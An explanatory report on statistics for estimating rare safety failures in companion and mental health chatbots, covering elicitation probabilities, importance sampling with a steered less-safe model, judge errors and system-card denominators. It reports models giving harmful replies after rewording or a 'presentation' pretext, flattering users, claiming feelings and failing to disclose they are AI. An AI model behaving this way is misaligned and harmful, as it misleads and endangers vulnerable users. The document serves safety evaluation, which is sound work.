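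*Beyond Simulations* (2026) applies the rule to real conversations with a mental health chatbot. Clinicians reviewed a random sample of 600 for signs of suicide or self-harm risk that the system had missed, without knowing what the automatic checks had flagged. With no missed cases in 600 conversations, the upper bound on the miss rate is 0.5% of all conversations. If 1 conversation in 100 involves such a risk, the sample would contain about six of them, and a miss rate of 0.5% of all conversations would mean missing half of the conversations that involve risk.

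### Why 3,000 turns are not 3,000 tests

Turns from the same conversation aren't independent, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent turns would, as *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) points out. In a conversation with one calm user, 30 turns without a failure may provide little more evidence than the first turn alone. If a test of 100 conversations with 30 turns each finds no failures, a bound of 1 in 1,000 per turn is therefore unjustified, because it treats all 3,000 turns as independent.

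A standard correction estimates how many independent observations the turns are worth:

N_eff = N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

where N is the total number of turns, m the number per conversation and ρ the correlation between two turns of the same conversation. The denominator is the factor that widened the spread among users who share a character. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), which used the correction for repeated answers from the same health worker, put ρ at 0.10–0.20. At 0.20, the 3,000 turns count as about 440, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.7%. If the turns of a conversation always succeed or fail together, they count as 100, and the bound is 3%.

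The correction was designed for averages and is only a rough guide when a test finds no failures. Such a test also can't be used to estimate ρ, because every label is the same. The safe approach is to count conversations instead of turns. If 100 conversations contain no harmful turns, then with 95% confidence, fewer than 3% of such conversations contain one. For conversations of equal length, the per-turn failure rate can't exceed the per-conversation rate, so 3% is a safe upper bound for turns too.

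Running the same scenario many times has a similar weakness. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, split the uncertainty of an average into two parts. With M scenarios and N runs of each, the variance of the average is

(τ² + v/N) / M.

Here τ² is the variance of the true failure rate between scenarios, and v is the average variance of a single run. Extra runs of the same scenarios shrink only v/N. Suppose that one scenario in ten fails 10% of the time and the rest never fail, so the average rate is 1%. Dividing 10,000 runs evenly among 100 scenarios gives a standard error of 0.31 percentage points, while running 10,000 different scenarios once each gives 0.10. More runs won't correct for unrepresentative scenarios.

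### Forecasting the worst query

Running a prompt repeatedly shows how close it came to failing. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared single runs of Llama 3.1 8B with the majority verdict over 20 runs, and the two differed on about 7.5% of prompts. Even the majority verdict loses information, because a prompt that fails in nine of 20 runs still counts as a pass.

The *elicitation probability* of a query keeps that information. It is the chance that the query produces the harmful behaviour when the model is sampled once. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use it to define two kinds of risk for n queries with elicitation probabilities p₁, …, pₙ:

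- The *worst-query risk* is the largest of them, max(p₁, …, pₙ).
- The *aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one harmful reply if the model answers each query once, 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

If a model has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 on each of 10,000 queries, its worst-query risk is 0.01% but its aggregate risk is 63%. If a second model has a probability of 63% on one query and zero on the others, both risks are 63%. A developer could repair the second model by finding and fixing that query, but fixing one query would barely reduce the first model's aggregate risk.

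Before release, a developer has perhaps a thousand test queries and wants to know about the worst of a million. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, extrapolate as follows:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every test query.
2. Transform each into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find the share S of test queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b.
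4. Extend the line. The worst of n queries should lie near the top 1/n of the distribution, so set S = 1/n, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and convert back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

For an invented example, suppose that 1 test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and 1 in 1,000 has one of at least 1%. A line through those two points gives these forecasts:

| Number of queries | Worst-query risk |
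|---|---|
| 100 (observed) | 0.1% |
| 1,000 (observed) | 1% |
| 10,000 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 13% |
| 1,000,000 | 26% |

In this example, no test query fails more than about once in 100 tries, but the forecast for a million queries includes one that fails about once in four tries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For many kinds of data, the largest values in big samples follow one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution, whose tail makes ln S a linear function of the score. They support this choice mostly by showing that it works, but also by an analogy to how language models improve with training.

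The researchers tested their forecasts on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 model-written queries about each. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

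However, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If 72% of forecasts were off by at most one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by more than three on average. Because the line uses only ten points, it is sensitive to which queries are in the sample. Most of these tests also measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because that takes much less compute than sampling whole replies. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku with sampled replies, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

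The method extrapolates from a few test queries to the many that follow release, and it assumes that both come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing the test set from past usage or a beta test, but they acknowledge that attackers adapt and that people put models to new uses. For a companion, even a new character or memory feature could change the distribution. Even if the line fits the test data well, a thousand first messages from curious testers won't include the message that someone sends after months of confiding in the same character.

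### Sampling from a less safe model

Estimating a very small elicitation probability takes many replies. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first estimated these probabilities by brute force. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around the safeguards. They compared one reply per request, in which the model always chose the most likely continuation, with 10,000 randomly sampled replies.

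| Model | Requests with a harmful output, one reply | Requests with at least one harmful output, 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74% for Llama-3.1-8B is a share of requests, not of replies. A request with a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful output on each try has a 63% chance of producing at least one in 10,000 tries. Most people will never send the same message 10,000 times, but a popular product receives many similar messages in a day.

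*Importance sampling* gets similar estimates from far fewer replies. Angell and colleagues build a less safe version of the model by adding a vector to its activations, much like the correction that holds a model near the assistant persona but in a harmful direction. They sample replies from this version and have a judge label them. Then they weight each harmful reply by how much less likely the original model was to write it:

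estimate = (1/k) × Σ [P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ).

Here k is the number of replies, P(xᵢ) and Q(xᵢ) are the probabilities of reply xᵢ under the original and the less safe model, and h(xᵢ) is 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 if it isn't.

Suppose the original model writes a certain harmful reply once in 10,000 tries, and the altered model writes it once in ten. Each appearance then gets a weight of 1/1,000. In 500 replies from the altered model, it appears about 50 times, so the estimate is 50 × (1/1,000) / 500, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the original model's rate. In 500 replies from the original model, it would probably not appear at all.

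The altered model has to stay close enough to the original to keep the importance weights stable. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the two models' predictions and switch to the original model after the first part of the reply. They tune the strength of the alteration, the blend and the switching point on a tenth of the requests. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

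The smallest estimates are harder to trust. Some are below 1 in a billion, too small to confirm with 10,000 brute-force samples. If the original model also has a way of failing that the altered one rarely shows, the estimate will usually be too low, and the tester will see no sign of the error. This is a real concern for companions because a model pushed towards harm may encourage suicide outright, while the original typically fails by missing a hint and carrying on chatting.

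The wording of a request greatly affected the probability of a harmful reply. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rephrasings of each of 309 requests. Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful reply to "What is the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes?" was about 1 in 8 million, but it was 28% for the rephrasing most likely to get one. A safety test that uses one wording per scenario therefore samples only one point from a wide range of probabilities.

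Predictions based on the estimates for 30% of the rephrasings were close to the worst-case risk in the other 70%. The description suggests that rewordings of the same request appeared in both groups, which would make this task easier than it sounds.

Importance sampling also needs the model's weights, so a company can use it on its own products but outside testers usually can't. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compares other estimators on tiny models with one to four layers, for events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Some methods often found no examples of the event and estimated its probability as zero, while one tended to overestimate. The paper's own method breaks a rare event into a chain of more likely steps and multiplies their probabilities, and it had less bias on two of the three models. But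 the method that overestimates could still score best when the scoring penalized underestimates heavily, as a safety audit presumably would.

### One dataset, several summaries

The invented data below illustrate how to summarize test results. They come from ten simulated users, with three runs each. Each run has a harm score from 0 (safe) to 10 (most severe), based on its worst reply.

| User | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average | Worst |
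|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to E, each | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |
| G | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| H | 0 | 0 | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| I | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| J | 8 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 10 |

The mean over all 30 runs is 1.5, a score that would suggest a mildly clumsy product.

A *quantile over users* is the level that a stated share of users do not exceed. Nine of the ten users have an average of 3 or less, so the 90th percentile is 3. It would still be 3 if user J's average were 4, or if the scale went up to 1,000 and J's average were 1,000. In finance, this measure is called value at risk, and *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) notes the common criticism that it ignores everything beyond the chosen point.

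*Expected shortfall*, also called conditional value at risk or CVaR, is the average loss within a chosen worst share of cases. The worst 20% of users are H and J, so the expected shortfall is (3 + 9)/2 = 6. J's loss does affect this figure, but two users with losses of 6 each would give the same one. The result also depends on the chosen share. It is 9 for the worst 10% and 3.1 for the worst 50%. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no generally accepted procedure for choosing the share in any field that uses the measure, so a report should set the share before the test.

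The *worst of k attempts* takes each user's worst run and averages over users. With k = 3 it is (1 + 2 + 9 + 3 + 10)/10 = 2.5. It brings out H, whose average of 3 almost hides a single terrible run. But it makes H and J look nearly alike, although H had one bad run and all of J's were bad. It also grows with k. For the same data it is 1.5 with one attempt, 2.1 with two and 2.5 with three. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) deals with this by plotting the score for each k from 1 to 10, using ten answers to each of 60 cases.

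Requiring a model to succeed on every attempt can change how models rank. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran 507 business tasks 20 times each. Kimi-K3 solved 93.89% of the tasks at least once but only 17.60% every time. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth by average success rate (58.31%) but second by the share of tasks solved in all 20 attempts (46.89%).

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, measure the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles of ten repeated runs. This gap more than doubled when users revealed a task over several turns instead of all at once. The measure suits tasks such as coding and mathematics, where a conversation gets credit for its best attempt. A safety version would have to score each conversation by its worst reply, and even then ten runs would usually miss a disaster that occurs in one in 100 runs.

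Whether a tail measure changes a comparison depends on the data. In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) scored 11 models on 901 socially sensitive prompts and calculated the expected shortfall for the worst 5%. They report that models with similar averages can differ more than twofold in the tail, but their published scores don't show this. Wherever one model's expected shortfall is at least twice another's, its average is at least 2.8 times as high. The two measures also rank the models identically, except that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro swap places, so the average would have compared the models nearly as well on those prompts. The scores are meaningful only for ranking, so a doubled score does not mean twice the harm.

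### When the judge is wrong

All these measures rely on a judge's labels. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies. In a harmless conversation of 100 turns, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%,

if the errors are independent. For ten turns it is 9.6%. A perfectly safe model would therefore appear to get much worse in long conversations, and companion products would suffer most from the comparison. In practice a judge that misreads one user's dark humour will probably misread it again, so the errors clump and flag fewer conversations. At the extreme, all the false alarms would fall in 1% of conversations.

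Sampling a query many times raises the same problem. In the brute-force test by Angell and colleagues, a judge that wrongly flagged 1 reply in 10,000 would have marked 63% of requests as producing harm even if none did. The actual false-alarm rate was probably much lower, because the judge they used flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B. If false alarms were spread evenly, their average rate on that model can't have been much above 2 in 100,000. At that rate, false alarms could explain at most 17.9 of the 74 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B. They could explain more if the judge makes more mistakes on Llama's style of reply.

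A tester can correct an average rate by having people label a sample of replies. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the standard formula, which in simpler notation is

θ = (r − f) / (s − f).

Here θ is the true failure rate, r the share of replies the judge flags, f its false-alarm rate and s its *sensitivity*, the share of real failures it catches. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 1,000, s is 90% and f is 1%. The judge then flags 1.09% of replies, eleven times the true rate, and only about one flag in 12 is correct. The formula recovers the true 0.1% only if the tester knows f almost exactly. Estimating f as 0.9% doubles the result to 0.21%, and estimating it as 1.1% makes the result negative. Estimating f to within a tenth of a percentage point takes about 38,000 harmless replies with human labels.

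When failures are rare, false alarms therefore distort the raw rate far more than misses do, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows for content moderation. A cheaper remedy is to have people check every flagged reply, which removes the false alarms but doesn't catch failures the judge missed.

A judge's misses matter most when it flags none of the n conversations tested. If it catches a share s of harmful conversations, the upper bound on the harmful rate rises from 3/n to 3/(n × s). With s at one in five, 3,000 conversations with no flags rule out only rates above 0.5%, rather than 0.1%. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges on live customer transactions, concludes that a judge's rate of 0% can't bound the true rate without independent human data, because s is unknown. So people also have to read a random sample of the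 conversations the judge passed.

Human labels also contain errors. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated replies about mental health. Their agreement was "poor" on every factor (below 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement). It was lowest, at 0.087, on whether the chatbot kept proper boundaries, which is one of the main concerns with a companion chatbot. A judge's false-alarm rate therefore depends on which expert supplied the labels. A narrow, concrete standard, such as whether the reply gave a dose, will probably produce more consistent labels than a broad one.

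### From one query to a whole conversation

Forecasting and importance sampling were both built for a single query and a single reply. A tester could treat a whole simulated user as the query, run the conversation many times and record how often it contains a harmful turn. In principle, the top-ten fit would then work as before. But measuring a rate of 1 in 1,000 from about ten failures takes 10,000 runs, which at 100 turns per run means a million replies for one simulated user.

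Exhaustive search is not a practical alternative for long conversations. The branching conversations that Salmani and Lewis searched in full had 2,048 paths at 11 messages, and they would have about 2.5 × 10³⁰ at 101 messages.

Angell and colleagues sketch an extension of importance sampling to several turns, which multiplies the weights of all the model's replies together. The product becomes more variable with each turn. If the turns are independent and each turn's weight has an average of 1 and a variance of 0.1, the average squared product after n turns is 1.1ⁿ. That is about 1.9 after seven turns and 13,800 after 100, when a handful of runs would dominate the estimate. Using the less safe model for only one or two turns would limit the growth, but the tester would have to guess where the trouble starts.

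The extension also needs a model of how the user responds to each reply. The weights correct for having used a less safe chatbot, but not for an unrealistic user. *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026) found that an ordinary simulator failed to carry out its assigned goal in 137 of 500 conversations, often by skipping steps or doing them out of order, and an improved one still failed in 34. In *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), real people succeeded in 61% of their tasks with an assistant, while five simulators built on a small Llama model succeeded in 7–40%. Excluding failures caused by the users or the test software, the success rates were 75% for people and 30–70% for the simulators. Errors of that size would make an estimated rate of 1 in 10,000 unreliable.

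Neither method extrapolates from short conversations to long ones. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) had models play characters who must decide, minute by minute, whether to eat something or wait. The hazard was nearly flat for some models and spiked early for others. For Llama-3.1-8B and one other model, it spiked early and rose again after minute 14. A tester who stopped at minute ten would have no sign of the second rise.

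*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tries to guarantee safety over a whole conversation instead of estimating it. Multiplying the guarantees for each turn gives a bound that weakens quickly as turns are added, so the method groups similar turns to get a tighter one. A guarantee that covers each reply separately would still miss harm that builds up across replies that each pass the standard.

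A more practical option is to cut a real transcript just after the user's message at turn 150 and treat everything up to that point as one long query. The model then has only one reply to write, so the single-query methods can estimate the chance of a harmful reply given that history, without a simulated user. To turn this into a rate per conversation, the tester also needs to know how often such histories arise. *TRACE* makes the same requirement explicit by averaging each turn's risk over the histories that the model itself produces. An operator can use its logs to estimate how often such histories arise, although the logged histories come from whichever model was running at the time.

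## What published safety scores count

Developers usually publish safety results as percentages, and the same transcripts can produce very different percentages depending on the denominator. For example, an invented product has 1,000 users in one week, and each has two conversations of ten turns, for a total of 2,000 conversations and 20,000 replies. Forty of the conversations involve someone at risk. The model gives 30 harmful replies, all within 12 of those 40 conversations. Those 12 conversations belong to eight users, and four of the 12 conversations end on a harmful reply.

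| Failure rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Final replies | 4 / 2,000 | 0.20% |
| All replies | 30 / 20,000 | 0.15% |
| Conversations with at least one harmful reply | 12 / 2,000 | 0.60% |
| At-risk conversations with at least one harmful reply | 12 / 40 | 30% |
| Users with at least one harmful reply that week | 8 / 1,000 | 0.80% |

All five figures are correct, so the developer could honestly publish a safety score of 99.85% or 70%. The final-reply rate leaves out eight of the 12 bad conversations because the model recovered before the end. The failure rate for at-risk conversations is 200 times the rate for all replies, and it is the closest of the five to what a person in crisis can expect.

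### From a message score to a conversation rate

A *system card* is a document in which a developer describes a model's safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) uses two of these denominators. In the standard tests, a judge checks only whether the model's final response violates policy. In the mental health tests, a simulated user reacts to what the model writes, and the judge checks every reply. The score for the mental health tests is the share of replies that comply with policy, or 1 − p, where p is the per-turn failure rate.

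Checking every reply catches failures that the model later recovers from. But if the score is a share of all messages, a bad reply affects it less when the conversation has many good ones.

The message score doesn't determine the per-conversation failure rate F, but it does limit it. Suppose every conversation has n replies. The average number of harmful replies per conversation is then np. A conversation that fails contains at least one harmful reply and at most n, so the average must lie between F and nF:

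F ≤ np ≤ nF.

Since F can't exceed 1, this gives

p ≤ F ≤ min(1, np).

F is lowest when the harmful replies fill whole conversations from beginning to end. It is highest when they are spread as thinly as possible, and this ceiling is the union bound again. For GPT-5.5 Instant and conversations of 20 replies, the bounds are:

| Test | Compliant messages | Lowest possible F | F if replies fail independently | Highest possible F |
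|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.999 | 0.1% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.963 | 3.7% | 53% | 74% |
| Self-harm | 0.913 | 8.7% | 84% | 100% |

The length of 20 is an assumption, because OpenAI doesn't give a conversation length with the scores. At that length, the self-harm score could come from a model that fails in fewer than one in ten simulated conversations or from one that fails in all of them. OpenAI could replace this range with a single number by using its existing labels to count the conversations that contain a violation.

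GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant both scored 1.000 on mental health. Because that score is rounded, the per-turn failure rate could still be as high as 0.05%, which would mean a failure in up to 1% of 20-reply conversations.

If conversations differ in length, the ceiling still holds with the average length in place of n, but the floor doesn't. For example, if 99 conversations have one safe reply each and one conversation has 101 harmful replies, more than half of all replies are harmful, but only 1% of conversations contain one.

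Message scores also make changes between versions hard to interpret. On emotional reliance, the share of violating messages rose from 0.5% for GPT-5.3 Instant to 3.7% for GPT-5.5 Instant, but OpenAI reports that the change was not statistically significant. A few hundred independent messages per model would normally be enough to make a difference of that size significant. So either the test was small or the violations were concentrated in a few conversations. The latter would put F towards the lower end of its range.

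### What other cards report

OpenAI kept the simulated-user test in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update of 7 October, and in *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which introduced GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. Both also include MentalHealthBench, a test of mental health conversations that isn't limited to emergencies. OpenAI's newest card, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), followed on 17 November and includes assessments of biological, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities. These assessments measure the most a model can do, so they don't estimate how often it fails an ordinary user.

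OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has a stricter measure for *jailbreaks*, which are attempts to trick a model into giving harmful help. If an attacker has n attempts, the model succeeds only if it avoids unsafe assistance in all of them. The same rule would work for a conversation with a distressed user, where the model would succeed only if all n of its replies were safe.

The card's main measure, the *safe completion rate*, covers a model's actions as well as its words. OpenAI also tested Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence. Usually no single message in these conversations reveals the user's intent, so a judge has to see the whole history to score the replies.

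Anthropic reports single-turn and multi-turn results separately. In its September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, it reports that the model gave undesirable responses to single-turn harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. In multi-turn tests, the model did about as well as its predecessor, Mythos 5, so the single-turn results alone would not have shown how multi-turn performance changed. A June 2026 card from Anthropic also has separate results for suicide and self-harm and for disordered eating.

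Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* describes the single-turn test for suicide and self-harm. Claude receives one message with no earlier conversation, so the failure rate is the hazard at turn 1 for that set of messages. It doesn't measure how earlier replies or a stored note affect Claude's response.

Published safety scores can change. Google DeepMind covers safety performance in its model cards and may revise a card after publication, according to its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). OpenAI compares each new model with the latest versions of older ones, whose scores may differ from those at launch. It also corrected GPT-6 Astra's health scores 19 days after publishing them. A quoted safety score therefore needs its date and the model version.

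Outside testers have begun to publish results on a similar scale. In August 2026 the research organization Transluce reported on more than 50,000 simulated conversations between users in crisis and 77 model variants. The conversations contain over a million messages, or about ten turns each if that total includes both user and model messages. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis but still sometimes struggled with creative writing and roleplay about suicide. This matters for companion products because people commonly use them for roleplay.

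### OpenAI's prevalence figures

An operator with live traffic can count people as well as replies. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how often ChatGPT users showed signs of serious distress in October 2025:

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
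| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

These figures describe how often users are at risk, not how often the model fails. They are more than a year old, and OpenAI warned that they could change substantially as its methods and users changed. The two figures for suicide use different definitions. The share of users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts, so dividing one by the other wouldn't give the number of such messages per at-risk user.

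OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports that more than one billion people use ChatGPT each week. If 0.15% of them still show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, that is about 1.5 million people a week.

The number over a year could be far higher, depending on whether the same people show such signs each week. For a fixed group of users who are all active every week, the yearly share would range from 0.15%, if the same people showed signs every week, to 7.8% (52 × 0.15%), if no one showed them in more than one week.

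The message figure shows how easily an average over all traffic can hide failures in at-risk turns. Suppose that one message in 2,000 carries a sign of suicidal thoughts, and that the model replies harmfully to 8.7% of those messages and to no others. (The 8.7% comes from the simulated self-harm test and is only an illustration.) The model's overall failure rate would be about 1 in 23,000, so 99.996% of its replies would be safe.

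In the same post, OpenAI estimated that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability in longer conversations". It tested them on long conversations selected because they were likely to produce failures. OpenAI doesn't define reliability there. If it means the share of conversations without a failure, fewer than 5% of these conversations contained one. If it means the share of compliant replies, almost every 20-reply conversation could contain a failure.

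The claim is still useful as a baseline for its date because it covers the kind of conversation in which OpenAI had admitted its safeguards could weaken. But a later figure would be comparable only if OpenAI used the same conversations, denominator and standard. Even clinicians applying the same standard may disagree, and those who rated responses for OpenAI agreed with one another 71–77% of the time.

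### Three missed cases in 20,000 conversations

*Beyond Simulations* counts failures in real use, which few published studies do. It covers Ash, a mental health support chatbot with a separate classifier that checks for signs of suicide or self-harm risk. The researchers drew 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to research use of their data.

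A language model judged every conversation four times. Two clinical psychologists then read the conversations that the model had flagged but Ash's classifier had not, and a third settled disagreements. A conversation counted as missed if the psychologists confirmed a risk and the user had received no crisis resources in Ash's replies or in an automatic banner.

| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
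| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Judge's runs needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Conversations the judge flagged | 576 | 224 |
| Of these, conversations the classifier also caught | 300 | 156 |
| Conversations sent to psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Conversations with a confirmed risk | 45 | 35 |
| Conversations with a risk and no crisis resources | 3 | 0 |

The same three cases give very different rates. The researchers report the first two rates below, and the others are calculated from their counts. The intervals are exact 95% confidence intervals that treat conversations as independent.

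| Denominator | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 20,000 conversations | 0.015% | 0.003–0.044% |
| 800 that the judge flagged | 0.38% | 0.08–1.1% |
| 536 of those in which the classifier or the psychologists found a risk | 0.56% | 0.12–1.6% |
| 80 with a confirmed risk that the classifier had missed | 3.8% | 0.8–10.6% |

The 0.38% slightly understates the failure rate for at-risk conversations, because it covers all 800 conversations and the psychologists found no risk in 264 of them. The last row measures how often Ash's own replies failed to make up for a miss by the classifier.

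All three cases involved self-injury without suicidal intent, and none was flagrant. In one, the only sign was the letters "SH" in the user's last message. In another, Ash urged the user to contact someone, and the user promised to, but Ash gave no hotline number. In the third, Ash calmed the user without giving crisis resources, and the user later left a grateful comment. The review found no missed case of suicide risk. If the review could catch every case, the 3/n rule would put the rate of missed suicide risk below 0.015% of conversations.

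Nobody in this review read the conversations that neither the judge nor the classifier had flagged, so the researchers call their estimate a lower bound. The separate random sample of 600 conversations limits the number of missed cases only loosely, because its upper bound of 0.5% would still allow 100 in 20,000 conversations.

The flagging rule was stricter in December, which creates another gap. All three misses came from September, when one flag in four was enough to send a conversation to the psychologists. The drop to zero in December could mean that Ash had improved or that fewer doubtful cases reached a human reader.

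The audit also measures whether users received crisis resources, which is a narrower standard than whether every reply was safe. A conversation passed if the banner appeared, regardless of what Ash wrote beneath it. Replies that encouraged a delusion or dependence on Ash would not count as failures.

Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, the company behind Ash. The other two are at Northwestern University and New York University (NYU), and NYU's ethics board approved the study. The paper gives the counts at each step, so readers can calculate other rates, as above, but they can't check the conversations that nobody read. A repeat of the study by outside researchers would be more useful than another 20,000 conversations reviewed in the same way.

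### Opening turns and later turns

Counting crisis resources misses most of the harms particular to chatbot companionship. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests for nine kinds of behaviour that may encourage unhealthy attachment, including flattery, claims to have feelings, offering the chatbot as a replacement for human relationships, and failing to disclose that it is an AI when the user treats it as a person.

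The benchmark has 969 opening messages. Of these, 322 come directly from WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT logs, and the other 647 are rewritten from real messages. The researchers generated replies to each message from three older models. Every requirement that at least one of the models violated became a check for newer models, for a total of 3,147 checks. Claude Opus 4.6 judged the replies, and two judges from other companies ranked the models almost identically.

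Among 26 models, Grok 4.7 had the lowest violation rate, failing 13.8% of checks. But it failed at least one check on 32.2% of the messages. GPT-6 Astra came second, at 19.2% of checks and 40.7% of messages. Each message had about 3.2 checks, so Grok 4.7 could have failed on at most about 45% of messages (the union bound), which would happen if it never failed more than one check on the same message. The actual 32.2% is closer to that maximum than to the 13.8% rate per check, which means that the failures were fairly spread out across messages.

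Huang and colleagues tested later turns with 728 checks on 229 WildChat conversations of two to five turns. At each turn, the model received the real conversation up to that point and wrote one reply. A model failed a check if any of its replies in that conversation violated it. Grok 4.7 failed 20.1% of the checks and at least one check in 39% of the conversations. GPT-6 Astra failed 24.0% of the checks. All 15 models tested on both opening messages and conversations failed in a larger share of the conversations.

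That rise doesn't show that the models get worse as conversations continue. A model that gives several replies has several chances to fail each check. The researchers also chose conversations in which ChatGPT's first reply was clean and a later one was not, so the more provocative messages tend to come after the first turn. To test whether models get worse, researchers would need to measure the hazard at each turn (the chance of a first failure there, given none earlier) in conversations chosen without regard to where failures occurred.

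The 15 models ranked in a broadly similar order on opening turns and later turns, with a rank correlation of 0.73. But Claude Opus 4.7 fell from fifth on opening turns to 11th on later ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 from sixth to 14th, mainly because both used far more flattery and human-like speech in the later turns. A developer of AI companions who chose between models on opening-turn scores would have overrated these two.

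An overall rate also hides the categories where a model does badly. Grok 4.7 failed 53.1% of the checks on disclosing that it is an AI, and GPT-6 Astra failed 58.9%. The researchers describe violations as behaviours that earlier work links to risk, not as demonstrated harms, so a 39% failure rate here can't be compared with a rate of missed suicide risk.

### Why tests and live traffic disagree

*Beyond Simulations* tested Ash on ten prompts about self-harm and suicide, 100 times each. Ash gave a harmful reply to the initial prompt in 0.4% of runs, and in 10.0% after a follow-up message said the request was for a presentation. The second rate is about 670 times the rate of missed risks in live conversations, which was 0.015%.

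Part of that ratio comes from the different denominators. The judge and either the classifier or the psychologists found a risk in 536 of the 20,000 live conversations, or 2.7%, whereas every test prompt concerned self-harm or suicide. This accounts for a factor of 37. The remaining factor of 18 reflects other differences, since the test prompts sought harmful content, the model ran without its classifier and banner, and a harmful reply is a different failure from a missing hotline number.

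Testers also choose difficult cases on purpose. OpenAI built its tests around cases in which its existing models did not yet give ideal responses, and it warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. The first filters for *EUDAIMONIA* kept 1,047 of 1.4 million English prompts, about one in 1,300. This selection makes a test efficient. At a failure rate of 0.015%, a random sample of 1,000 conversations would usually contain no failures, and two models could look identical even if one failed several times as often.

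Testing with prompts chosen because they defeated older models can also exaggerate progress, since those models will score badly on them. In its GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI acknowledges that it expected GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol to score lower on its fixed set of jailbreak prompts because attackers had written them to defeat earlier models. To test whether the gains carried over, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used to generate training data.

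The October 2025 update to GPT-5 shows how much a reported improvement can depend on how it is measured. The table gives the reduction in responses that did not meet OpenAI's standard. The figures for automated tests are derived from the compliance scores in OpenAI's post.

| Area | Automated tests | Live traffic | Clinicians' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar conditions | 89% | 65% | 39% |
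| Suicide and self-harm | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 94% | 80% | 42% |

The last column isn't directly comparable with the others, because the clinicians compared the update with GPT-4o, while the other columns compare it with the August version of GPT-5. In two of the three areas, the automated tests show a larger improvement than live traffic. The result also depends on how narrowly the developer defines a category. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the score for self-harm intent alone rose from 0.874 to 0.933, which means failures fell by 47%.

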